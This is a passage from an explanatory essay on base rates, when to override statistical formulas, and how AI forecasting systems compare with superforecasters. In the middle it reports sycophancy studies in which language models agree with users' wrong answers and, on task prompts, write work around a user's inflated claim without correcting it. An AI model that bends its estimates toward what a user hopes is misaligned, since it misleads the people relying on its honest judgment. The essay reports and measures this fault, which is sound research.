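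Wang and colleagues also found that the language models' accuracy changed when they presented the same patient's data as a table, as code or as prose. Rewriting records as prose can introduce errors too. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, had language models turn 1,190 heart patients' records into narratives, then extracted the facts and compared them with the originals. The average consistency score was 94.6 percent, which is high, but an important fact could still have been changed.

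The comparison favored the conventional models, because only they had learned from the hospital's own patients. Including solved examples in the prompt often helped the language models. Training them further on patient outcomes has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which it produced the best predictions of readmission and diagnosis at the time, and another in which language models still did worse than conventional ones. The gap may be smaller now, since the 15 models date from 2024 and 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since. *Automatic Cardiac Risk Management Classification using large-context Electronic Patients Health Records* (2026) again found that a purpose-built model did better than general language models that had received no training for the task, but the task was to identify patients eligible for a heart-risk program, not to forecast their outcomes.

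A language model can't work out how often patients at a particular hospital return just by being more capable in general. Where suitable records exist, a current model can write the code to fit a conventional formula to them and report the result, which is the actuarial method in Meehl's dispute. It can also help choose the inputs. Wang and colleagues found language models better suited to identifying which facts about a patient were likely to affect an outcome than to predicting the outcome. Kuncel and colleagues similarly say that human experts are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

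## When is a case exceptional enough to depart from the formula?

A formula can only use the facts its designers put into it, and sometimes the fact that matters most is missing. In Meehl's example, as Recht retells it, a professor goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance that he goes near zero, whatever the formula gives. Psychologists use the term "broken-leg cue" for a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

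In Grove and Meehl's version, the figure is 84 percent and the professor is in a hip cast. They explain why this cue deserves so much trust. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows how a hip cast limits movement, so there is hardly any doubt about the fact or what follows from it. The cue also has to be missing from the formula, or the forecaster would count it twice. It is missing because it is rare. If the professor broke a leg every few months, his 90 percent record would already include the Fridays he spent in a cast.

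A colleague might instead say that the professor has been gloomy all week and called the new film an insult to its audience. This is weaker evidence than a broken leg, even if it makes a better story, because gloomy weeks are common, nobody can verify a mood, and people often go to films they have complained about. His record presumably already includes many gloomy Fridays. Lowering the forecast from 90 percent to 10 percent requires evidence that is 81 times as likely if he stays home as if he goes out. A hip cast can meet that standard, but if gloom is 1.5 times as likely on the Fridays he stays home, the forecast should fall only to 86 percent.

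### How often does an override have to be right?

Suppose a forecaster changes the formula's forecast from 90 percent to 10 percent in a batch of cases. The expected Brier score gets worse the further a forecast is from the share of cases in which the event happens, so the change improves the score only if the event happens in fewer than half of them. In general, the break-even point is halfway between the two forecasts. A change from 90 to 60 percent improves the score if the event happens in fewer than 75 percent of the cases, so a modest adjustment needs much less justification than a reversal.

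A few excellent overrides can't make up for many poor ones. Suppose the forecaster overrides the formula in 100 cases, and 20 of them are real broken legs, where the event never happens. In the other 80, the formula is right and the event happens 90 percent of the time.

| | Cases | Expected score at 90% | Expected score at 10% | Total change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exceptions | 20 | 0.81 | 0.01 | −16.0 |
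| Ordinary cases | 80 | 0.09 | 0.73 | +51.2 |

The overrides more than doubled the average penalty, from 0.23 to 0.59, though the forecaster may well remember the 20 that succeeded. Overriding would have lowered the average penalty only if at least 45 of the 100 cases had been real exceptions.

That is hard to achieve because real exceptions are rare. Suppose 2 cases in 1,000 are real exceptions. If the forecaster spots both but also mistakes 1 in 50 ordinary cases for an exception, only 1 in 11 of his overrides is justified. For overriding to improve his results, he could raise no more than two false alarms in the thousand cases. Exceptions therefore have their own base rate, which people who are good at noticing unusual things can easily neglect.

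Grove and Meehl use a similar argument against experts who cite the broken-leg example to defend their own judgment. Where an expert and a formula agree, they score the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. Since experts rarely did better than formulas, their departures can't have been right more often than wrong. The arithmetic is sound, though in the many studies that ended in near ties, the departures must have been right about as often as wrong.

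It also doesn't show that deliberate overrides fail. Grove and Meehl point out that many departures from the formula, perhaps most, may happen because experts weight evidence inconsistently, and the harm from these could outweigh the benefit of a smaller number of good, deliberate overrides. If so, telling experts never to override would make them worse, because they would give up the good overrides and still weight evidence inconsistently. Grove and Meehl suggested that experts start from the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether deliberate overrides improve predictions.

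### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A statistical risk tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw the scores and could overrule the tool for any reason. They did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention, so overrides of detention recommendations were not limited to rare exceptions.

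A judge might overrule the tool because she prefers to release more people, which reflects her values rather than a prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 85 percent who had the lowest scores.

Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this by extrapolating from the most lenient judges, because the court's shift assignments made it nearly random which judge heard a case. The results depend on that extrapolation. Without the nearly random assignment, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of the judges doing worse than the tool.

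An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the formula. On average, their decisions raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to detain at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released.

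The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who very probably did worse than the tool with a stronger group made up of everyone else. The stronger group overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used. Its judges had no more experience on average, though they were less likely to be former police officers. The two groups differed mainly in how they used facts the tool left out.

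In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their actual decisions, the weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more lenient toward defendants with warning signs in their files that did predict it.

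The weaker judges also reacted to vivid, recent cases that contained almost no information about the defendant in front of them. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by an average of 5.6 points over the next four shifts. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a chart in which the drop reaches about 12 points. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

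Some judges are skilled at overriding the formula, and their skill seems to last. After adjusting for noise, the correlation between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of the period was 0.64. A court could use judges' past performance to decide which of them should have discretion, but their confidence or years on the bench would be a poor substitute.

### Doctors with a prediction in front of them

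Doctors show a similar pattern, although the evidence is more mixed. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw background information about the patient. On average, the background information improved diagnoses but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, though both came from the same X-ray, the double counting described earlier.

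Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues on treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors chose no better than at random. However, they also cite a 2022 study by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Perhaps doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, especially for someone they know well. Or they may trust their own judgment too much, both at home and at work. The rate of departure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

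### "My case is different"

The person who tells a language model that a case is exceptional usually wants it to be. A woman opening a restaurant might say that the usual failure rates don't apply to her because she loves cooking, her friends adore her food and she will work harder than anyone. She may be sincere, but most people who open restaurants could probably say the same, including those whose restaurants later close, so these facts have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

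She might also mention that the hospital next door has signed a three-year contract to buy 200 lunches a day. Such a contract is rare, close to decisive and not reflected in the base rate, and she can show it to the advisor. She is the least neutral source, but no public record would have supplied this fact, the most important in the case, so an advisor that has learned to distrust users' accounts would miss it.

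The advisor therefore has to work out how much the claim is worth before anyone checks it. Suppose 2 percent of owners whose restaurants survive have a firm contract like this, compared with 0.2 percent of those whose restaurants fail. A confirmed contract then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that another 0.4 percent of each group would describe a friendly conversation with the hospital as a contract. The ratio for the claim alone is

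(2 + 0.4) / (0.2 + 0.4) = 4

Her experience had already raised the estimate from 60 to 75 percent. If her experience and the contract are independent evidence, her unverified claim of a contract raises it to 92 percent, and confirming the contract would raise it to 97. If the contract turns out to be only a conversation, the estimate returns to 75. So when she says "my case is different", the most useful reply is to ask which fact makes it different and how she knows it. Repeating that she is sure, or sounding more hopeful, shouldn't change the estimate.

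### How far do users move a model's estimate?

Language models often respond to what a user seems to want to hear, a fault called sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), researchers put a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong answer. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), the models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent across seven model families. The models would have answered some of the questions incorrectly anyway, and a choice between options doesn't show how far a probability moved.

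Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured probabilities directly. They asked models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. Each model answered once with no opinion in the prompt, once after reading that a named person believed in a particular outcome, and once after reading that the user believed in it. The second version matters because another person's opinion can be real evidence. If the same opinion shifts the model's answer further when it comes from the user, the extra shift is sycophancy.

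Compared with giving no opinion, giving the user's opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5's answer by 0.15 in log-odds, enough to turn 50 percent into 54. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40, enough to turn 50 percent into 60, but most of that shift also appeared when the opinion was someone else's. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, moved by 1.16, enough to turn 50 percent into 76, and almost all of that shift was due to the opinion being the user's. Sycophancy sometimes brought an answer closer to Bayes' rule, when a model had reacted too little to the evidence and the user pushed it in the right direction. This is unreliable, because a user who hoped for the opposite would have made the error worse.

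Those models are mostly small or old. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested 18 models, including the flagships of August 2026, with 11,172 prompts about 349 claims. The prompts expressed different degrees of belief in a claim without giving new evidence for it. Two other language models estimated how probable the user seemed to think the claim was and how probable the answer made it sound. The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the second estimate on the first, with both in log-odds. A score of 20 means the answer moves a fifth as far as the user's opinion. This slope would be a third weight in the regression used earlier to measure a judge's weights, and its correct value here is zero.

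| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose a model would give a neutral user an estimate of 50 percent. At a score of 28, its estimate would be about 40 percent for a user who seems to put the chance at 20 percent, and 60 percent for one who seems to put it at 80. At a score of 70, the estimates would be about 27 and 73 percent. The exact scores depend on which models are used as judges, but the ranking is stable.

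The second column of scores is more worrying for an advisor. It covers prompts in which the user asks for work that assumes the claim is true, and in which getting the claim right matters. All 18 models deferred more on these prompts than in conversation. A model may give an honest estimate when a user asks "Will my restaurant survive?" but write her loan application around a 95 percent chance of success without comment. Botas and colleagues don't think the model should refuse such work. When they asked for a sign that overstated a health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the number, while Grok 4.6 repeated it.

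A low score doesn't make a model a good advisor, because a model that never changed its answer would score zero. Botas and colleagues also chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, but people asking about their own lives usually know things it doesn't. A proper test of how a model handles "my case is different" would vary the user's hopes and facts separately, and check that only the facts change the model's estimate.

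### How should the advisor present its answer?

If the advisor gives only a final number, the user can't tell whether it considered the hospital contract or simply gave in to her enthusiasm. It should instead name the reference class, state its rate, and show what each fact did to the estimate. For the restaurant, with the invented figures used so far, the answer might look like this:

| Step | Effect on the odds | Chance of surviving three years |
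|---|---|---|
| New restaurants in general | Starting point | 60% |
| She has run two successful kitchens | × 2 | 75% |
| She loves cooking and her friends praise the food | × 1 | 75% |
| She says a hospital has signed a lunch contract | × 4 | 92% |

Below the table, the advisor should add that the last figure becomes 97 percent if the contract is firm and 75 percent if it isn't. She can then dispute a particular line, for example because the class includes restaurants much larger than hers. She can also see that her enthusiasm didn't change the estimate, which is easier to accept when she can see that other facts about her did. The multipliers will often be rough guesses, and the advisor should label them as such so that the layout doesn't suggest a precision they lack.

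The advisor should also keep its estimate separate from any advice about what to do. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that this happened even when the risk predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed one is easier to defend if things go wrong. An advisor that adds "so go ahead" to an estimate of 92 percent may therefore influence the user much more than one that gives only the estimate and leaves her to decide whether she can afford to lose her savings.

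Some users will accept whatever the advisor says. People who rely on a system about as often as it is right, as many think they should, can still decide badly if they pick the wrong occasions. On yes-or-no questions, someone who rejects a random fifth of the answers from a system that is right 80 percent of the time will be right only 68 percent of the time. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, because users treat the system's reliability as the probability that its answer is right, as most people do with the witness in the cab problem.

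One proposed interface asks for the user's own estimate, then shows the system's suggestion and how reliable it is, and calculates the combined probability. A slider lets the user see how the result depends on the starting estimate. Nobody has tested this design yet, and earlier experiments suggest that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can make them rely on the AI too little.

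Other users will reject a good forecast after one bad experience. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of that title. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model forecast, and seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. They forgave a human's mistakes more easily. An advisor that gives a restaurant a 75 percent chance of surviving should therefore say in advance that about one in four such restaurants will close, so that a closure doesn't look like proof that the method failed.

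*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. It hardly mattered whether they could change a forecast by 10 points or only by 2. Small adjustments also do little harm to accuracy. If the right forecast is 90 percent, moving it to 80 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, while moving it to 10 adds 0.64. But with a fixed limit of 10 points, the forecast that the professor with the broken leg will go to the movies could fall only to 80 percent. A better rule would let users make small changes freely, but allow a large one only when they can name a fact that someone else could check.

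## How do the best human and AI forecasters use base rates?

Experts in the studies Meehl collected seldom learned how good their predictions were. Forecasters in a tournament do learn this, because everyone gives probabilities for the same questions and the organizers score them against what happens. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast elections, wars and treaties. Each year the project picked out its most accurate 2 percent and called them superforecasters.

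In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner illustrate the project's advice by asking how likely the Renzettis, a family with a young son and a grandmother in a small house, are to have a pet. Most people start with the details, such as whether the boy wants a dog and whether the house has room for one. A superforecaster starts with the share of American households that have a pet, which the book gives as 62 percent, and only then asks how this family differs from the average. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of, and a number drawn from the details could be almost anything, so the base rate is a more sensible starting point.

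Superforecasters then move away from the base rate. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts from the tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the less skilled made rare, large revisions or repeated their first answer. Many small revisions can take a forecast far from the base rate.

### What the training experiments found

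In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) tested the project's advice by randomly assigning some of its volunteers to a short training in probability. The training taught them to look for reference classes, average their estimates when they had several, and watch for common biases. It improved calibration and discrimination, as did working in teams.

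*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years. The training took less than an hour, and people who received it had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than those of people who did not. Someone who would have scored 0.20 without training would have scored between 0.178 and 0.188 with it.

However, these experiments tested a package in which looking for comparison classes was only one item, and Chang and colleagues left the question of which items mattered to later research. The closest evidence comes from forecasters' written explanations of their forecasts. *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal About Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?* (Karvetski et al., 2022) found that the best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often than others did, weighed opposing arguments more, and wrote more about the past. This is a correlation,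 and careful people may look up base rates but forecast well for other reasons.

Satopää and colleagues (2021) studied in *Bias, Information, Noise* how training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters had improved accuracy. Their model attributes a forecaster's errors to bias, noise and a lack of information. Bias is a general tilt, such as giving every event too high a probability. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and a lack of information means that the forecasts vary too little with the outcome. About half of the gains came from less noise, and the rest came from less bias and more information.

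That is surprising if we think of base-rate neglect as a bias that training corrects. Perhaps the outside view helps mainly by making people consistent. Ten people who start from their impressions of the Renzettis will start from ten different estimates, and each may start from a different one tomorrow. If they all start from 62 percent, most of that variation disappears, even if none of them gets better at judging the details. Inconsistency was also the larger problem for the experts who predicted less accurately than formulas. But Satopää and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other parts of the training could also have reduced noise.

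### Why a group should be bolder than its members

The Good Judgment Project won the tournament by combining forecasts. It averaged its members' forecasts and then pushed the average away from 50 percent, which forecasters call extremizing. This seems to contradict the advice to stay near the base rate. The usual formula multiplies the log-odds of the average by a number greater than 1. With a multiplier of 2, an average of 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1).

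Suppose an event has a base rate of 50 percent, and three forecasters each know one independent fact in its favor with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each correctly estimates 75 percent, so the average is also 75 percent. But somebody who knew all three facts would put the odds at 27 to 1, or about 96 percent probability. The average is too low because each forecaster's estimate reflects only one fact, while the group has all three. Extremizing, which moves the average closer to 0 or 100 percent, can correct this. If all three had known the same fact, 75 percent would have been right and extremizing would have been a mistake. Tetlock and Gardner report that extremizing did little for teams of superforecasters, who had already told each other what they knew.

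*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) says that random errors also pull average forecasts toward 50 percent. If the right answer is 97 percent, a forecaster can guess 30 points too low but at most 3 points too high.

The usual formula has a flaw that matters for rare events, because it treats 50 percent as the starting point for every question. In the earlier example of companies that hide losses, the base rate is 10 percent and each of three independent reports has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three people who have each read a different report will all say 25 percent, and the right answer for the group is 75. Doubling the log-odds of 25 percent gives 10 percent, which is a move in the wrong direction. The group should instead extremize away from the base rate:

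pooled log-odds = base-rate log-odds + k × (average log-odds − base-rate log-odds)

Here k is the number of independent pieces of evidence the group has, which is 3 in this example and 1 if everyone has read the same report. With k = 3, the formula gives 75 percent. The group needs to know which base rate its members started from to use the formula.

If each member of a group anchors correctly on the base rate, the group's average forecast will be too close to it. The same applies to an advisor that averages several runs of a language model, if each run has found different articles. It doesn't apply to a single forecaster who has seen all the evidence.

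Language models have also needed extremizing for a different reason. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that models hedge toward 50 percent, for example by forecasting 60 percent when about 85 percent would be right. They suspect the cause is the training stage in which models learn from people's ratings of their answers. This hedging differs from over-anchoring on a base rate because it can pull a forecast away from the base rate. For example, a model with no evidence about the case might forecast 20 percent for an event with a base rate of 5 percent.

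Extremizing forecasts by formula may no longer help. Metaculus surveyed people who build forecasting bots, and *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares their answers with the bots' results in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Bots that extremized by formula tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.30, but the survey covered so many features that this could be chance.

### Have AI systems caught up?

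By mid-2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the tests that compare them directly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs one of these tests, ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions about events that have not yet happened. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values from 0.14 to 0.41). This does not prove that there is no difference.

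Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected at once. *Not So Fast*, its response, points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison is between improving AI systems and a fixed human record. FRI has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on the newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating had helped make them accurate.

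The company has a commercial interest, but its objections are fair. Its own evidence is weaker. It cites a Financial Times comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Before a cut in September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast at one point fell below 90. But everyone expected the cut, and forecasting 100 percent instead of 92 improves the Brier score for that one decision by only 0.0064.

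The AI used prices on prediction markets and similar trackers as its outside view. A market price is not a base rate, because traders have already taken the news into account. An advisor that starts from the price and then adjusts for the same news counts it twice, while one that doesn't adjust only repeats the market's forecast. *The copier line*, an August 2026 forum post, reports that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown.

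FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It does not seem to have published results from that round yet, so the claim of parity on ForecastBench still depends on the 2024 forecasts.

Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores for a team of the best bots against a team of professionals, where zero is a tie.

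| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 22 percent higher than the bots did, and a gap of 0.26 points means about a quarter of 1 percent higher. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The bots' improvement is much clearer. For spring 2026, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37, which excludes a gap close to the one a year earlier. Metaculus's statement that its professionals always led "by a large margin", which Good Judgment had cited, is no longer true.

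The best individual human forecasters are still ahead of the best bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots made the bot team worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so averaging does not make up for including many weak forecasters.

Any single announcement that an AI has beaten human forecasters deserves caution. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a system that beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Before a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts, the system had scored 0.0999 and lost. But recent evidence from several sources suggests that AI systems are catching up with the best human forecasters. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models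 couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings he cites are public, and on August 20 AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup.

### Questions that a database can answer

Base rates are much more useful for ForecastBench's dataset questions, which are generated from a template and a series of numbers, than for its other kind of question. One dataset question from 2024 was whether the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on December 15 than on December 8. A model with access to the records can count how often this happened in earlier years. If December 8 was unusually warm, it can count only the years that also had a warm December 8, when December 15 was usually colder. The reference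 class is obvious, the record is long and there is little news to consider. A person could do the same, but few would do it for hundreds of questions.

Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many concern a single event. Two questions from the same year were whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea and whether X, the social media company, would declare bankruptcy. A forecaster can find a bankruptcy rate for large companies, but X was heavily indebted and had a very rich owner, and no table includes many companies like that. Most of the forecaster's work is choosing a reference class and judging how far the case differs from it.

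AI systems first matched superforecasters on dataset questions, in May 2026. Two months later, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. FRI considers the second result more significant because dataset questions depend on looking up data and working out base rates, which suit language models especially well.

Past data can help answer some market questions too, though. Good Judgment notes that they include whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record and whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Climate records and goal tallies give a forecaster a good start on both. The published ranking doesn't separate questions like these from unprecedented ones, so a lead on market questions doesn't show that a system is good at the unprecedented ones.

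A simple base rate isn't enough for dataset questions either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* includes a baseline that uses no language model and forecasts every question of a given type at the rate such questions have resolved "yes". Its Brier score on dataset questions was about 0.17, better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent. An AI agent that could look up each series scored about 0.14. Also giving the agent the base rate for the question type hardly changed its accuracy, because it was already finding better data, which in effect gave it a narrower reference class.

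### Does telling a model to use base rates help?

An early test suggested that telling a language model to take the outside view can worsen its forecasts, even if the outside view helps people. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 questions from the company's internal prediction market. The model's Brier score was 0.122 with a plain request for a probability, and it worsened to 0.156 when the instructions first led the model through similar past events.

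Pratt and colleagues think the plain request did well by luck. PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities, and most of the events didn't happen. Strategies that made it reason first also raised its probabilities, which worsened its score. That explanation seems right for most of the strategies they tried, but not for base rates. On events that did not happen, the base-rate version scored 0.053, almost as well as the plain request's 0.050. On events that did happen, it scored 0.455, the worst of any method, compared with 0.341 for the plain request. This looks like over-anchoring. The model apparently gave too much weight to how rarely such events happen and too little to signs that this one would.

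The most thorough test is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), by Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers. They asked four models 100 questions, using 38 prompts. One prompt only asked for a probability, and the others added an instruction or changed the wording. The table shows how four of the instructions changed the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement.

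| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often the event occurs in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust for this case | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

None of the three improvements was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. A simpler analysis found the top two significant, but it treated all the forecasts as unrelated, even though different models answered the same questions. In a second study, telling models to start from the base rate and reason step by step gave no improvement over the bare request. So we can say only that the instruction may have helped a little.

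The Bayesian prompt clearly made accuracy worse, apparently because it made the models bolder without giving them new information. Their forecasts were 19.9 points from 50 percent on average, compared with 13.4 points for the bare request. This resembles the forecaster in the loan example who overreacted to the files. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds and then for new odds under various conditions, also made accuracy worse, by 0.023. A model that knows Bayes' rule still has to estimate the likelihood ratios, and these models seem to have estimated them poorly.

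These results come from older models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, whose average Brier scores of about 0.21 were not much better than always answering 50 percent. The models also couldn't search, so they had to recall any base rate from memory. Current models can look up past cases and count them, and may well do so without being told. The old results give reason to doubt that the wording of a prompt matters much, but they don't measure how much a base rate helps a forecaster who can find the right one.

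### How current agents take the outside view

Forecasting agents from 2026 are instructed to start from base rates. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays past prediction-market questions with only the news available at the time, and it publishes the full instructions given to 12 models. The agent first reads exactly what would settle the question. It must then "set the outside view first" by finding the base rate for a reference class and anchoring its estimate there. After that, it searches for evidence, does whatever calculations it can in code, and moves away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. The instructions in *AlphaBet* (2026), another forecasting agent, are almost the same.

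The instructions even supply a formula. If an event has happened k times in n years and t years remain, the probability that it happens at least once is

1 − e^(−kt/n)

If an event has happened three times in 30 years and is equally likely at any time, it has an 18 percent chance of happening in the next two years. That assumption doesn't hold for a flood when the river is already rising, so the estimate would be wrong.

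Nobody seems to have published a test that removes only the outside-view step from such an agent and measures the difference. Ye and colleagues compared agents with and without search, and with and without notes from earlier dates, but every version's instructions included the advice about the outside view. The survey of bot makers comes closest, and it found no relation between accuracy and working out base rates explicitly (a correlation of 0.02 across 41 bots). With so few bots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. Some of the makers who didn't ask for base rates probably used models that work them out unprompted.

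In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) give the base rate a larger role. Their agent must first choose a quantitative model, find the numbers the model needs and calculate a starting probability. To forecast whether a share will end the month above $200, for example, it would use the share's current price and usual volatility to calculate how often the price would end up there. The agent then lists facts the calculation leaves out, checks that they don't overlap, and gives each a multiplier, which a program applies to the odds.

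With GPT-5.4, this method scored 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.1342 when the same model searched and reasoned without a set procedure. Most of the accuracy came from the starting probability. On 369 questions about whether a price or other number would pass a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.0980, and the adjustments improved that to 0.0938. Adjusting away from the base rate helped on every benchmark, but when the agent got the size of an adjustment wrong, the adjustment was usually too large.

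These questions favor the method because a share price has a long record and a standard model. Cao and colleagues also did not test what happens without a starting probability, which would measure its value most directly. They did test the order of work on 37 questions. When an agent searched freely before building its model, its starting probability scored worse (0.0882 instead of 0.0802) and it needed twice as many searches. This result gives some support for putting the outside view first, but the sample is very small.

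Two 2026 experiments got opposite results on whether an agent should update its forecasts by arithmetic. In one, multiplying odds scored 0.0764 and letting the model weigh the facts in prose scored 0.0815 on the same 37 questions (lower is better). In the other, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, arithmetic did much worse than the agent's own judgment, which scored 0.088 on 80 questions. The best version of the formula described earlier, based on ratings of how typical the news is, scored 0.117. It had started from 0.136, so it closed less than half of the gap to the agent's own judgment.

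The difference may come from the evidence used in each formula. Cao and colleagues' agent had to merge or drop overlapping facts, and without that check its score worsened to 0.0824, no better than prose. The other formula updated after every search, and successive searches often return the same story. It did best when the researcher shrank each likelihood ratio heavily by raising it to the power of 0.35. An agent that can't tell whether its evidence is independent may do better with its own judgment than with a formula.

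An agent can also follow the instruction but pick the wrong reference class. Alur and colleagues list anchoring too strongly on an incorrect base rate as one reason repeated runs of the same model give different answers. To address this, they use a supervising model that reads all the runs, finds where they disagree and searches again, often to check a base rate.

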